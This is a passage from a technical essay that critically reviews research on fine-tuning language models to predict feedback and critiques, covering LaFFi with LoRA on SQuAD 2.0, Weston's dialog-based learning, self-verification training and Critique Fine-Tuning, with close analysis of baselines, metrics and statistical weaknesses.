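LaFFi leaves the original model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The technique is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Suppose that one of these, W₀, has d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning can change all d × k of its numbers. LoRA freezes W₀ and replaces it in the calculation with

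W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a constant that sets the scale of the change. The number r is called the rank, and it is much smaller than d or k. At the start, A contains random numbers and B contains only zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as before. Gradient descent then adjusts A and B. After training, the developer can add the finished product to W₀, and the model runs as fast as the original.

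The two small matrices, A and B, contain r(d + k) numbers in total. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8. At those sizes, a full square matrix has 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together have 8 × 8,192 = 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many.

Li and colleagues applied LoRA to the query, key and value projection matrices in each of the model's layers. These matrices are part of attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. The model uses them to compute a query, a key and a value for each token. The better a token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more of that token's value it receives. For example, when the model is about to name the source of the report, attention can bring in information from the word "Forbes" in the passage.

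LaFFi trains about 0.09 per cent of the model's parameters. Li and colleagues do not give the rank, but 8 would fit this figure. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 32 layers, so adapting three matrices in each layer makes 96. At rank 8, each matrix needs 65,536 trainable parameters, which gives a total of 6.3 million, or 0.09 per cent of the model.

Such a small update can work well. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to turn questions into database queries, and it got 73.4 per cent right when they trained 4.7 million parameters with LoRA, compared with 73.8 per cent when they trained all 175 billion. When they adapted the query and value matrices together, a rank of 1 did about as well as a rank of 64. Adapting only the query matrices was worse at every rank they tried. LaFFi also spreads a small update over several types of matrix, which is consistent with these results.

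*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2025) reports that, at the usual low ranks, LoRA does substantially worse than full fine-tuning in programming and mathematics but better preserves the model's abilities in other areas. Those experiments used about 100,000 prompt-response pairs or billions of tokens of text, so LoRA's weaker learning probably matters less with 932 examples. Preserving other abilities is especially useful in feedback prediction, because a model trained only to write critiques still has to answer questions afterwards.

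### Getting the model to answer again

At test time, the developer replaces LaFFi's training prompt, which presents an answer and asks for feedback, with one that contains two worked examples followed by the new passage and question. One example has an answerable question and the other has an unanswerable question. The model continues the pattern by giving an answer.

The fine-tuning data contains no examples of this step. A model that had learned too strongly to write critiques might respond to the Beyoncé question with "The predicted answer is incorrect", even though the prompt contains no predicted answer. The worked examples reduce that risk by showing the kind of text that should come next. Developers could also mix some ordinary question-and-answer records into the training data, but that would make it harder to tell how much the critiques had contributed.

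The worked examples can also cause problems. The untrained model often replied that the answer could not be found, which Li and colleagues attribute to an example in the prompt that gave the same reply. With two answerable examples, the model might almost never have abstained. Some of the errors that fine-tuning corrected were therefore reactions to one particular prompt, and a better prompt might have prevented some of them without any training.

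### The comparison with plain SFT

Li and colleagues used models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The smallest came from OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of LLaMA. At each size they compared LaFFi with plain SFT and with no fine-tuning, using the SQuAD 2.0 development set because they had no access to the official test set.

LaFFi did better than both alternatives at all three sizes, and accuracy and F1 improved as the models got larger. Plain SFT had mixed results, and at 3 and 7 billion parameters its accuracy was lower than with no fine-tuning. The large number of unanswerable questions may explain why training on correct answers made these models less accurate.

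If precision and recall have their ordinary meanings here, the untrained model abstained on about 78 per cent of the questions in the development set. Its recall of 8.53 per cent means that it correctly answered about 506 of the 5,928 answerable questions. Its precision was 19.23 per cent, so it gave about 2,630 answers in total and abstained on the other 9,243 questions.

The model's accuracy depends on how many of its 2,124 wrong answers were to unanswerable questions. If none were, it correctly abstained on all 5,945 unanswerable questions, and its accuracy was (506 + 5,945)/11,873 = 54 per cent. If all were, its accuracy was 36 per cent. If it abstained equally often on both kinds of question, its accuracy was 43 per cent. In all three cases, most of its correct responses were abstentions, and it correctly answered fewer than one in eleven answerable questions.

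Now let r be the share of answerable questions that a model gets right, and u the share of unanswerable questions that it answers anyway. Since the two groups are almost equal in size,

accuracy ≈ (r + 1 − u)/2.

A model that always abstains has r = 0 and u = 0, so it scores about 50 per cent. Another model scores higher only if its r is greater than its u. The table shows three invented models on the full development set, with F1 computed from precision and recall over all questions.

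| Model | Answerable questions answered | Answerable questions right (r) | Unanswerable questions answered (u) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50.1% | 0% |
| Always answers | 100% | 60% | 100% | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Answers selectively | 90% | 60% | 30% | 65.0% | 54.5% |

The first model is 20 points more accurate than the second, even though only the second can read. Plain SFT may have made the smaller models less like the first model and more like the second. Two thirds of the SFT training questions had answers, so training taught the models to answer more often, and each new answer to an unanswerable question lowered accuracy. Li and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the untrained model looked accurate because it abstained so often.

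LaFFi improved both F1 and accuracy relative to the untrained model, which is more impressive than a rise in either measure alone. A model could raise its F1 by answering more questions indiscriminately, or raise its accuracy by abstaining more. To improve both, LaFFi must have become better at finding answers, at recognising when there were none, or both. However, the untrained model's accuracy may have been well under 50 per cent, which would make it easier to beat than a program that always prints "the answer cannot be found". Future comparisons should include that program as a baseline.

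Some of the gain may also come from the format of the answers. A model without fine-tuning might reply to the Beyoncé question with a long sentence that contains "Forbes", and a strict scoring rule would mark it wrong. Both kinds of fine-tuning show the model short, clearly stated answers. Li and colleagues do not describe how they decided whether an answer matched, so it is hard to know how much format contributed.

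### How much the result can support

Li and colleagues trained and evaluated each model once. With 11,873 test questions, the standard error on an accuracy near 50 per cent is only 0.46 points, but that figure covers only the choice of test questions. Training on a different sample of 932 questions, in a different order, or with different random numbers in A would have produced a different model. With so few training examples, these effects could be much larger than half a point.

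LaFFi's lead over plain SFT at all three model sizes is weak evidence that it is the better method. If the two were equally good, LaFFi would still lead at all three sizes one time in eight on any one measure, assuming the trials were independent. These trials shared a sample of training questions, so an unusual sample could have affected all of them. Repeating each run five times would have been a better use of computing power than adding model sizes, and with LoRA the repeated runs would need little of it.

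The paper does not give learning rates or the number of passes through the data. These matter because the two methods have targets of very different lengths, and settings that work well for a 20-word critique may work poorly for a single word such as "Forbes". Poor tuning would make the plain SFT baseline easier to beat. Accuracy dropped under plain SFT, which is a reason to suspect that a better-tuned version could have performed better.

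All the results also come from one dataset, a limitation that Li and colleagues acknowledge. The dataset is unusual for this purpose because much of the score depends on knowing when to abstain. Feedback such as "the passage does contain the answer" directly corrects over-abstention. LaFFi might have a smaller advantage, or none, on a task where every question has an answer.

The comparison is fair in the number of examples but not in cost. SQuAD 2.0 provides 130,319 training questions with correct answers or labels marking them as unanswerable. Someone who wanted the best reading-comprehension model would train on all of them instead of choosing 932 and paying people to write critiques. LaFFi also does not reduce the need for correct answers, since its annotators could see one for every question. The method is most practical when a task has only a few hundred questions with known answers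 and experts are willing to explain the model's mistakes.

The most serious problem is that LaFFi differs from plain SFT in several ways at once. Its input includes the model's own answer, and its targets are much longer and contain explanations. Explanations might improve the results even without any criticism of the model's answers. Two extra training runs would help separate these possibilities.

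| Run | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | Passage, question | Forbes |
| Explained answer | Passage, question | Forbes. The passage attributes the report to Forbes. |
| Critique without the answer | Passage, question, "Billboard" | Incorrect. The passage never mentions Billboard. |
| LaFFi | Passage, question, "Billboard" | The full critique |

If training on explained answers matched LaFFi, the explanations would account for the gain, and collecting the model's mistakes would be unnecessary. If training on critiques without answers still improved on the untrained model, that would be good evidence that learning to criticise helps a model answer. Li and colleagues ran only the first and last of the four.

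## Why learning to predict a critique can improve answers

LaFFi fine-tunes models only to predict feedback on answers, but they also got better at answering. There are four possible explanations. Predicting a verdict may require knowing the answer. Critiques may carry more information than other labels. They may also train parts of the model's internal representation that rare rewards don't affect. Li and colleagues suggest that LaFFi improved the way attention connects related words. Some of these are good reasons to expect critiques to work better than rewards, but none convincingly explains why LaFFi did better than training on the correct answers.

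### A network that has to find the answer first

A student who doesn't know the answer to a question can't foresee whether the teacher will say "right" or "wrong". Weston (2016), in *Dialog-based Language Learning*, built this idea into a memory network, a small question-answering model that chooses its answers from a list. It answers a question in four steps:

1. It turns the question and each stored sentence into vectors by adding up learned vectors for their words.
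2. It compares the question with every sentence and takes a weighted average of the sentences, in which closer matches count for more.
3. It combines this average with the question vector and repeats the comparison, so the second search can use what the first one found.
4. It compares the resulting vector, u, with a vector eᵢ for each candidate answer i, and converts the scores into probabilities pᵢ.

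To predict the teacher's reply, Weston added one more step, a weighted average of the candidate answers:

o = Σ pᵢ(eᵢ + β[y = i]).

Here y is the student's answer, the bracket is 1 for that answer and 0 for all others, and β is a learned vector that marks it. The network combines o with u and uses the result to score the possible replies. After training, Weston removed the extra layers, which left an ordinary question-answering network.

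Multiplying out the formula gives o = Σ pᵢeᵢ + p_yβ, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the student's answer. The student's answer appears only in the last term, so it can affect the predicted reply only through p_y. Suppose the candidates for the Beyoncé question are "Forbes", "Billboard" and "A magazine".

| Network's probabilities, in that order | Weight on β if the student says "Forbes" | Weight on β if the student says "Billboard" |
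|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the first row, the later layers can learn that a large amount of β means "right" and a small amount means "wrong". In the second row, o is the same whichever answer the student gave, so the network has to predict the same reply to both. If half the students' answers are right, the lowest loss it can reach is 0.69, by giving each verdict a probability of 0.5. A network that gives the true verdict a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 0.05. To reach that loss, gradient descent has to make the answer probabilities less even, and the network uses these same probabilities when it answers.

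However, a verdict alone doesn't guarantee that the correct answer ends up with the highest probability. A network that gave "Forbes" a probability of 0 and the two wrong answers 0.5 each would also separate "Forbes" from the wrong answers, but it would never answer "Forbes". This works poorly when there are many candidates. With 100, each wrong answer would get only about 0.01, which is hard to tell from 0, while putting all the probability on the correct answer gives a gap of 1.

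A reply that names the correct answer removes the ambiguity. The network uses the same word vectors for replies and answers, so the easiest way to predict "No, the answer is Forbes" is to make o similar to the vector for "Forbes". Training on such replies therefore directly rewards a high probability on "Forbes".

### Weston's results

Weston tested the network on two datasets. bAbI has very short stories about people moving between rooms, with questions such as "Where is Mary?" Each version had 1,000 training questions. MovieQA has about 96,000 training questions about films. A program wrote the students' answers and got 50, 10 or 1 per cent of them right. A simulated teacher replied using templates, with six wordings for praise and six for criticism.

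The most striking results come from dialogues without reward. Each cell gives the percentages of test questions answered correctly when 50, 10 and 1 per cent of the students' answers were right.

| Training method | bAbI | MovieQA |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate every student answer | 90, 34, 19 | 51, 29, 27 |
| Imitate only rewarded answers | 20, 22, 29 | 22, 21, 21 |
| Feedback prediction | 100, 98, 99 | 60, 53, 58 |
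| Rewarded answers and feedback prediction | 98, 99, 99 | 61, 56, 50 |

Feedback prediction reached 98 to 100 per cent accuracy on bAbI, while reward-based imitation reached 20 to 29 per cent. Reward-based imitation is a weak baseline here because it had no rewarded answers to train on and was effectively guessing. Imitating every answer is a better baseline, and it did well only when half the answers were right. The experiment shows that a network can learn without rewards, although the teacher's replies named the correct answer whenever the student was wrong.

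When rewards were available, combining feedback prediction with reward-based imitation worked best. Averaged over all ten types of supervision that Weston tried on MovieQA, the combination scored 69, 60 and 50 per cent, compared with 52, 45 and 40 for feedback prediction alone and 52, 38 and 34 for imitation alone. Rewarded answers train the network directly to answer questions, and the replies let it learn from wrong answers as well.

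Differences of a few points mean little here. One reviewer of the NIPS 2016 paper noted that networks with no useful training signal scored from 20 to 29 per cent on bAbI, and asked for error estimates. With 1,000 test questions, the standard error of a score near 25 per cent is only 1.4 points, so much of that spread must come from differences between training runs.

Weston also tested wrong answers that followed a pattern, instead of the random ones used in the main experiments. The teacher gave only verdicts, half the students' answers were right, and half of the wrong ones were "bathroom". Accuracy fell from 93 to 68 per cent, probably because the network could now predict many verdicts without using the story. For example, with six equally common rooms, predicting "no" after "bathroom" and "yes" after any other answer would be right about two thirds of the time.

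Real models' mistakes follow patterns too. LaFFi's untrained model mostly replied that the answer could not be found. Two thirds of the training questions had answers, so a guess of "incorrect" would usually have been right. Training the model on a dataset that only labeled those replies correct or incorrect would therefore have taught it very little about reading.

### Judging an answer without knowing the right one

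In Weston's network, the student's answer can affect the predicted reply only through the network's own answer probabilities. A modern language model can instead attend directly to the passage and the student's answer while it writes the critique. For example, "Billboard" does not occur in the Beyoncé passage, so a model could learn to call any name missing from the passage incorrect. It would then correctly reject "Billboard" without knowing who reported the story.

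Xu, Cai and colleagues raise a related objection. A language model generates its answer before the judgment, so learning to write judgments does not necessarily improve the answers. Luo and colleagues' result in mathematics supports the objection, since training on short critiques alone made the model much less accurate.

LaFFi's format blocks the simplest shortcuts because the critique includes the correct answer, so the model has to find that answer in the passage to predict the critique. Some of this skill at finding answers will probably carry over to ordinary questions, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

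The best evidence that judging can improve answering in modern models comes from *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026). They trained three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with reinforcement learning. They rewarded one copy of each model for solving problems, and another only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. They then tested both copies on six mathematics benchmarks and on judging solutions written by a different model.

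| Model size | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to judge | Judging: before training | Judging: trained to solve | Judging: trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained to judge were about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. Training to solve did not reliably improve judging, since it made the mid-sized model a worse judge and the largest one a better judge. The models trained to judge also wrote shorter solutions, averaging 1,152 tokens at 7 billion parameters, compared with 4,458 for the model trained to solve.

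Training to solve problems, the usual method, helped the smallest model only a little, so matching it is not a strong result. When that model answered each MATH500 problem by majority vote over many attempts, it got 52.2 per cent right before training, 54.2 after training to solve and 55.2 after training to judge. Another experiment tested whether models could recover from mistakes. GPT-4.1 inserted errors into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, and the models had to continue from there. The model trained to judge succeeded more often than the untrained model, while training to solve helped only slightly. This suggests that training to judge taught the model to notice errors partway through a solution.

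This experiment differs from LaFFi in two ways. First, the researchers balanced the data so that half the solutions in each batch were right, and they dropped problems on which every attempt had failed. The model therefore could not do well by always predicting the same verdict. Second, the model could reason before judging, whereas a model trained on LaFFi's critiques has to predict the annotator's words immediately. One good way to judge a solution is to work through the problem again, and reinforcement learning then rewards that reasoning as well as the verdict.

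### Information in verdicts, hints and answers

A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information, while a critique that names the correct answer among N equally likely candidates carries log₂ N bits. If the Beyoncé passage contained eight plausible names, "Forbes" would carry 3 bits. MovieQA covers about 75,000 people, films and other entities, so naming one carries up to 16.2 bits. Learning that an answer is wrong only rules out that answer, which provides 0.19 bits with eight candidates and about 0.00002 bits with 75,000.

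These figures assume the learner has no idea which answer is correct. If a model already gives "Forbes" a probability of 0.8, being told that this is correct provides only 0.32 bits. Most of the remaining words in a critique may be unpredictable, and so carry information in the technical sense, without helping anyone answer questions. An example is the annotator's choice between "incorrect" and "wrong".

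Weston's experiments allow a more practical comparison because he varied what the teacher said after a wrong answer. The results below are for feedback prediction, again with 50, 10 and 1 per cent of the students' answers right.

| Teacher's reply | Example from bAbI | bAbI | MovieQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "No, that's incorrect." | 93, 54, 30 | 48, 34, 24 |
| Hint | "No, they are downstairs." | 97, 99, 66 | 58, 58, 42 |
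| Reason | "No, because John moved to the bathroom." | 98, 99, 100 | 43, 44, 33 |
| Correct answer | "No, the answer is kitchen." | 99, 96, 99 | 60, 57, 58 |

The results for verdicts fit the information argument well. A verdict carries 1 bit on average when 50 per cent of the answers are right, 0.47 bits when 10 per cent are right, and 0.08 bits when 1 per cent are right. The 1,000 bAbI verdicts therefore provide 1,000, 470 or 80 bits in total. Accuracy is 93 per cent with 1,000 bits, 54 per cent with 470, and 30 per cent with 80.

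When feedback names the correct answer, learning to predict it may amount to supervised training. The reasons given as feedback in bAbI don't help to settle this. "Because John moved to the bathroom" contains the answer, so it is unsurprising that reasons worked as well as answers. Hints are more useful evidence because they narrow down the possibilities without naming the answer. On MovieQA, when 1 per cent of the students' answers were right, feedback that named the answer raised accuracy by 34 points over feedback that only said whether the student was right. Hints raised it by 18 points. When 10 per cent were right, hints worked as well as answers.

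In bAbI, a single hint leaves several rooms possible, but a network trained on hundreds of hints may learn the rule that fits them all, which is that a person is in the last room they entered. MovieQA's hints were very basic. If the model answered "Who directed Monsters, Inc.?" wrongly, the teacher would reply that the correct answer is a director. This may have helped Weston's small network learn that "who directed" asks for a director, but any pretrained language model already makes that connection. Hints would need to be more specific to help a modern model as much.

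More informative feedback did not always produce better results. On MovieQA, feedback that gave reasons did worse than hints whatever the share of correct answers, and slightly worse than plain verdicts when half the answers were right. The position of the feedback also mattered. In another version of bAbI, the teacher said only that the answer was wrong, then gave the correct answer when the student asked for help. Feedback prediction scored between 15 and 23 per cent, no better than guessing. Weston attributes this to the question no longer coming immediately before the feedback. This should be less of a problem for a language model that can attend to the whole dialogue.

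Another NIPS reviewer pointed out a missing baseline, which would extract the correct answer from a reply like "No, the answer is Timothy Dalton" and train on it as an ordinary answer. Reward-based imitation discards such replies, so it was an unfairly weak comparison. Weston didn't run the stronger baseline, but he did train the network to imitate an expert who was always right, which should be close to it. On MovieQA, the network did considerably better when trained to give the correct answer than when trained to predict a reply containing it. Imitating the expert scored 80 per cent there, and 100 on bAbI. With corrections in the teacher's replies, feedback prediction scored 57 to 60 per cent on MovieQA, and 62 to 69 when combined with rewarded answers.

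Theoretical work also supports this. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) consider a learner searching for a hidden sequence of L reasoning steps, with S options for each step. They measure difficulty as, roughly, the number of attempts the learner can make while the reward of the next one remains uncertain. The last column gives this number for five steps with ten options each, ignoring constant factors.

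| Feedback | Growth | L = 5, S = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is correct | S^L | 100,000 |
| Position of the first mistake | S × L | 50 |
| Correction of the first mistake | L | 5 |
| Full correct solution | Constant | 1 |

A learner that knows where its first mistake is can settle one step at a time, trying at most ten options for each of the five steps. If the feedback gives the correction, the learner can settle that step at once. But feedback in words is not automatically better than a number. In one of the paper's examples, a learner bets on a coin whose chance of heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5, and the reply is "match" or "miss", which contains exactly as much information as a reward of 1 or 0. A more informative reply would add, for example, that the coin seems to favour tails. If the feedback is random text, the learner cannot solve the problem.

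These results assume that the correct hypothesis is among those the learner considers, that the feedback is right on average, and that the learner can recognise when a hypothesis contradicts the feedback. They apply to a learner that eliminates hypotheses between attempts. Fine-tuning a model to predict the same feedback may use much less of the information in it.

Even so, the ranking is a problem for LaFFi. It puts the full correct solution first, as the most informative feedback, and for the Beyoncé question that solution is just "Forbes", the target in plain SFT. The information argument can explain why a critique would be better than a score of 0. For the same argument to explain why a critique would be better than the correct answer, the critique must add information, either by giving a reason that tells the model where in the passage to look or by showing the model its own mistake.

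### Learning when successes are rare

If a model answers one question in 100 correctly (a success rate ε of 0.01), then 99 of every 100 answers contribute nothing to training in the simplest form of reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues use this to explain why predicting critiques helps alongside reinforcement learning. Their analysis consists of two propositions, one about what rewards miss and one about what critiques add.

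The first proposition starts from the noise in the gradient. Suppose a fraction ε of answers succeed and the rest contribute zero. If any one component of the gradient has average m and root-mean-square size s among successful answers, then over all answers its average is εm and its root-mean-square size is √ε × s. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore √ε × m/s. Since m can't be larger than s, the ratio is at most √ε, or 0.1 in this example. Averaging over n answers multiplies it by √n, so the model needs on the order of 1/ε = 100 answers before the signal is as large as the noise. Even with 100 answers, there is a 37 per cent chance that none is correct, though every one of them could have a critique.

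The same proposition describes a limitation that more data would not remove. A model can change its internal representation of text in many directions, but the successful answers may provide a gradient along only a few of them. For instance, if a model only succeeds when the passage contains a single name, it can't learn from its successes how to choose between two names. Song and colleagues define a set of low-signal directions, in which the successful answers' average squared gradient is below a threshold η. At the start of training, the reward gradient within that set is at most ε√η, which is 0.002 when ε = 0.01 and η = 0.04.

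According to the second proposition, training on critiques moves the representation in these neglected directions. After T steps, the expected squared distance moved is proportional to

TV + T²D²,

where V measures how much the critique gradient varies within the low-signal directions and D is the size of its average there. Over 100 steps, the first term grows to 100 times its initial size and the second to 10,000 times. A consistent difference between the model's predicted critiques and the real ones therefore soon becomes the main source of movement.

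The result depends on several simplifications. The answers and the critique gradients all come from the model as it was before training. The policy is a softmax over scores that are linear in the learned representation, and the final layer stays fixed. The researchers assume that critiques vary in every low-signal direction and that the model's initial predictions are wrong on average in at least one of them. The first proposition limits how far rewards can move the representation over the course of training, whereas the second calculates how far critiques would move it if their initial gradients never changed.

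More importantly, the theorem shows that the representation moves, not that the model's answers improve. Song and colleagues state that they "do not prove reward improvement here", and the assumptions don't require a critique to be true or relevant. Random comments would satisfy the assumptions if they varied enough and differed on average from what the model expected. Learning to predict such comments would move the representation, but the model's answers might get worse.

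Weston's results suggest that rare successes matter less when the task is simple. With 1 per cent of the students' answers right, the 1,000 bAbI dialogues with verdicts contained about ten rewarded answers. Imitating those ten was enough for 91 per cent accuracy because the task is so simple. On MovieQA, imitating about 960 rewarded answers gave only 26 per cent. Verdict-only critiques are as uninformative as rewards when nearly all of them are "no", and learning to predict them gave 30 per cent accuracy on bAbI and 24 per cent on MovieQA.

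The theory therefore gives a plausible reason to add detailed critiques to reinforcement learning when a model usually fails, and Song and colleagues' experiments support doing so. The theory doesn't apply directly to LaFFi, which did not use rewards. LaFFi's baseline was plain SFT, which gets a gradient from a correct answer on every question, however often the model itself fails.

### LaFFi's attention maps

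Li and colleagues looked for an explanation in the attention weights of their 7-billion-parameter model. They averaged the last layer's weights over its 32 attention heads and plotted them as heatmaps for the untrained model, the plain SFT model and the LaFFi model. They sampled several questions from the development set but discuss only the Beyoncé question.

Li and colleagues point out two changes in the LaFFi heatmap. The model's tokeniser splits "Beyonce" into three pieces and "$115" into four, and the pieces of each attend to one another more strongly. Words such as "million", "in music" and "the second year" also attend more to "ear", the first piece of "earning". They interpret these changes as better local and global dependencies, and suggest they may be why LaFFi scores higher.

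This is weak evidence, partly because of which words are highlighted. The question is who reported the story, so the useful change would be more attention to "Forbes" when the model is about to answer, but none of the highlighted regions shows this. A stronger link between "million" and "earning" would be more relevant to a question about how much Beyoncé earned.

Some change in attention was inevitable, because LoRA trained the query and key matrices that determine the attention weights. It also trained the value matrices, whose effect doesn't appear in a heatmap. Because the heatmap averages over 32 heads, an increase of 0.02 could mean that every head changed slightly, or that one head went from 0 to 0.64 while the other 31 stayed the same.

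A single example can't show whether the changes are typical, or whether they occur more often on questions that LaFFi gets right. Measuring the same attention weights on all 11,873 development questions would answer both questions, but it would only establish a correlation. To test whether the changes cause the improvement, researchers could run the LaFFi model with the untrained model's attention weights substituted in the last layer. If accuracy stayed the same, the changes in the heatmap would not be the reason for the improvement.

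## Comparing critique training with imitation on reasoning problems

Li and colleagues did not compare LaFFi with its most natural alternative, training on correct answers that come with explanations, but Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) made a similar comparison for mathematics in *Critique Fine-Tuning*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write solutions to 50,000 questions and critiques of existing answers to the same questions, then fine-tuned three small models on each set separately. All three solved more problems after training on the critiques than after training on the solutions. This is the best evidence that learning to criticise can work better than learning to imitate. Later work makes it harder to interpret, because critiques of a single problem produce most of the same improvement, and some of the models involved also improve when their training rewards are random.

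### Critique Fine-Tuning

The questions come from WebInstruct, a dataset collected from educational and quiz websites. About 65 per cent are mathematics, and the rest range from physics to business. Language models had extracted and tidied the answers, but nobody had checked them. Wang, Yue and Chen estimate that more than half are wrong, although GPT-4o accepted about 56 per cent of the answers.

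GPT-4o received each question with the student's answer and instructions to explain briefly whether the answer was right, then give a verdict. For example, one answer about cell division claimed that mitosis produces eggs and sperm. GPT-4o replied that meiosis produces them, approved the rest of the answer and gave the verdict "wrong".

As in LaFFi, the loss covers only the critique. Training made one pass through the data in batches of 512, which is about 98 updates. At test time the model simply solves the problem, following an ordinary instruction to reason step by step. (Having it critique its own solutions first gave worse results.)

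Each of the three baselines used plain SFT on 50,000 solutions. The first used WebInstruct's original answers, the second used WebInstruct answers that GPT-4o had judged correct, and the third used GPT-4o's own solutions. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on six benchmarks. GSM8K has school word problems, Minerva-Math has university-level science questions, and MATH, OlympiadBench, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 have competition problems. All three models have 7 billion parameters.

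| Model | No fine-tuning | Original answers | Answers GPT-4o accepted | GPT-4o's solutions | GPT-4o's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 16.1 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 20.2 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

Critique training beats the best baseline in each row by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points. The last two columns give the most informative comparison, because the same teacher wrote both sets of targets and both contain reasoning as well as a conclusion. The extra explanation in a critique therefore can't account for the whole difference, though it might in LaFFi.

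### The controls

Wang, Yue and Chen ran most of their further tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training data | Average |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's critiques | 57.1 |
| Shorter critiques by GPT-4o | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o's critiques of the model's own answers | 55.1 |
| Critiques by GPT-4o-mini | 52.0 |
| Critiques mixed with 50,000 ordinary solutions | 54.8 |
| Critiques, then 50,000 ordinary solutions | 51.6 |
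| The same ordinary solutions alone | 49.7 |
| GPT-4o's solutions | 50.4 |

Critiques tend to be longer than solutions, so training on them involves more text. A model trained on critiques about as long as the solutions still scored 4.8 points higher than one trained on GPT-4o's solutions, so length explains at most about 2 points of the 6.7-point gap.

Li and colleagues took care to collect critiques of the model's own mistakes, but in this experiment the model learned at least as much from critiques of other models' answers. Developers could therefore reuse one set of critiques for several models, at least in mathematics.

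The result for GPT-4o-mini weakens the objection that critiques merely pass on knowledge from a strong teacher. Training on its critiques gave a score of 52.0, which Wang, Yue and Chen compare with 40.4 for training on accepted WebInstruct answers. That baseline is too easy to beat. Solutions written by GPT-4o-mini would be a fairer one, but they did not test it. Still, 52.0 is also slightly above the 50.4 for solutions by the stronger GPT-4o, so the weaker teacher's critiques were at least as useful as the stronger teacher's solutions.

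The trained model also outscored its teacher, GPT-4o, on some tests. It scored 67.5 on AMC 2023 and 20.0 on AIME 2024, while a slightly earlier version of GPT-4o scored 47.5 and 9.3. GPT-4o was far ahead on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, with 74.7 against 47.5. The trained model can't have acquired its advantage on the math tests by copying GPT-4o. Most likely, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had considerable mathematical ability from pretraining, and the critiques helped it use that ability.

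Adding ordinary solutions to critique training lowered the score, and Wang, Yue and Chen suggest that the two kinds of training may conflict. This conclusion depends heavily on a few questions. AIME 2024 has 30 questions and AMC 2023 has 40, so a single AIME answer changes the six-benchmark average by 0.56 points. One AIME question and two AMC questions account for about 60 per cent of the drop from 57.1 to 54.8 when the solutions were mixed in. On the four larger benchmarks, the average fell by 1.3 points with mixing and by 3.2 points when the model was trained on the solutions afterwards.

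The main comparison is more robust. Without AIME and AMC, critique training beats the best baselines by 4.6, 11.2 and 7.1 points, which are larger leads than with those tests included. However, the researchers chose checkpoints, the saved versions of a model during training, by their scores on MATH-500. These 500 problems come from the MATH test set, so the MATH scores are not an independent test. Without MATH, the two Qwen models keep leads of 9.0 and 6.6 points, but the lead for DeepSeek-Math-7B falls to 2.1. Wang, Yue and Chen give no error estimates, and a gap of that size could easily come from differences between training runs.

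The advantage of training on critiques also depends on the quality of the solutions. The researchers repeated the comparison on MetaMathQA and NuminaMath, training one model on each dataset's existing answers and another on GPT-4o's critiques of them. On the four larger benchmarks, training on critiques beat imitation by 21.4 points with WebInstruct's answers, 14.5 with MetaMathQA's and only 2.4 with NuminaMath's, which were the best to imitate. Anyone who already has good solutions should expect critiques to bring only a small improvement, which may not justify the cost of generating them.

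Wang, Yue and Chen checked a sample of 50 critiques and found faults in about 20 per cent. In one case, the student had reached √4191 where the correct expression contained √213. The critic multiplied √213 by an unexplained √19.67, got the student's figure and declared the solution correct.

### The cost compared with reinforcement learning

Wang, Yue and Chen also compared their model with two versions of SimpleRL, an open replication of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 that starts from the same Qwen model. One version used only reinforcement learning, and the other was first trained on solutions from a stronger model.

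| Method | GPU hours | Average on five benchmarks | Average without AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 1,152 | 48.9 | 52.8 |
| Solutions, then reinforcement learning | 1,152 | 50.9 | 57.0 |
| Critique Fine-Tuning | 8 | 50.2 | 57.8 |

Critique training thus reached about the same accuracy with 1/144 of the computation. However, the 8 hours do not include the computation GPT-4o used to write the 50,000 critiques. Reinforcement learning used about 8,000 problems and needed only their final answers to compute rewards. The comparison is useful to someone who can buy critiques from a stronger model, but it is little help in estimating how much computation training takes when no stronger model is available.

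### Is imitation a fair opponent?

Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's solutions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K from 85.4 to 77.4, and on MATH from 49.8 to 45.5. The scores may have fallen because imitation replaced an approach that suited the small model with one it could copy only imperfectly. Poor solutions are a less plausible cause, because GPT-4o is much better at these problems than a 7-billion-parameter model.

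Chen and colleagues suspected the same of reference solutions in programming. Critique training avoids this problem because its targets are responses to requests for critiques, not solutions. The model learns to write critiques like GPT-4o's and can still solve problems in its own way.

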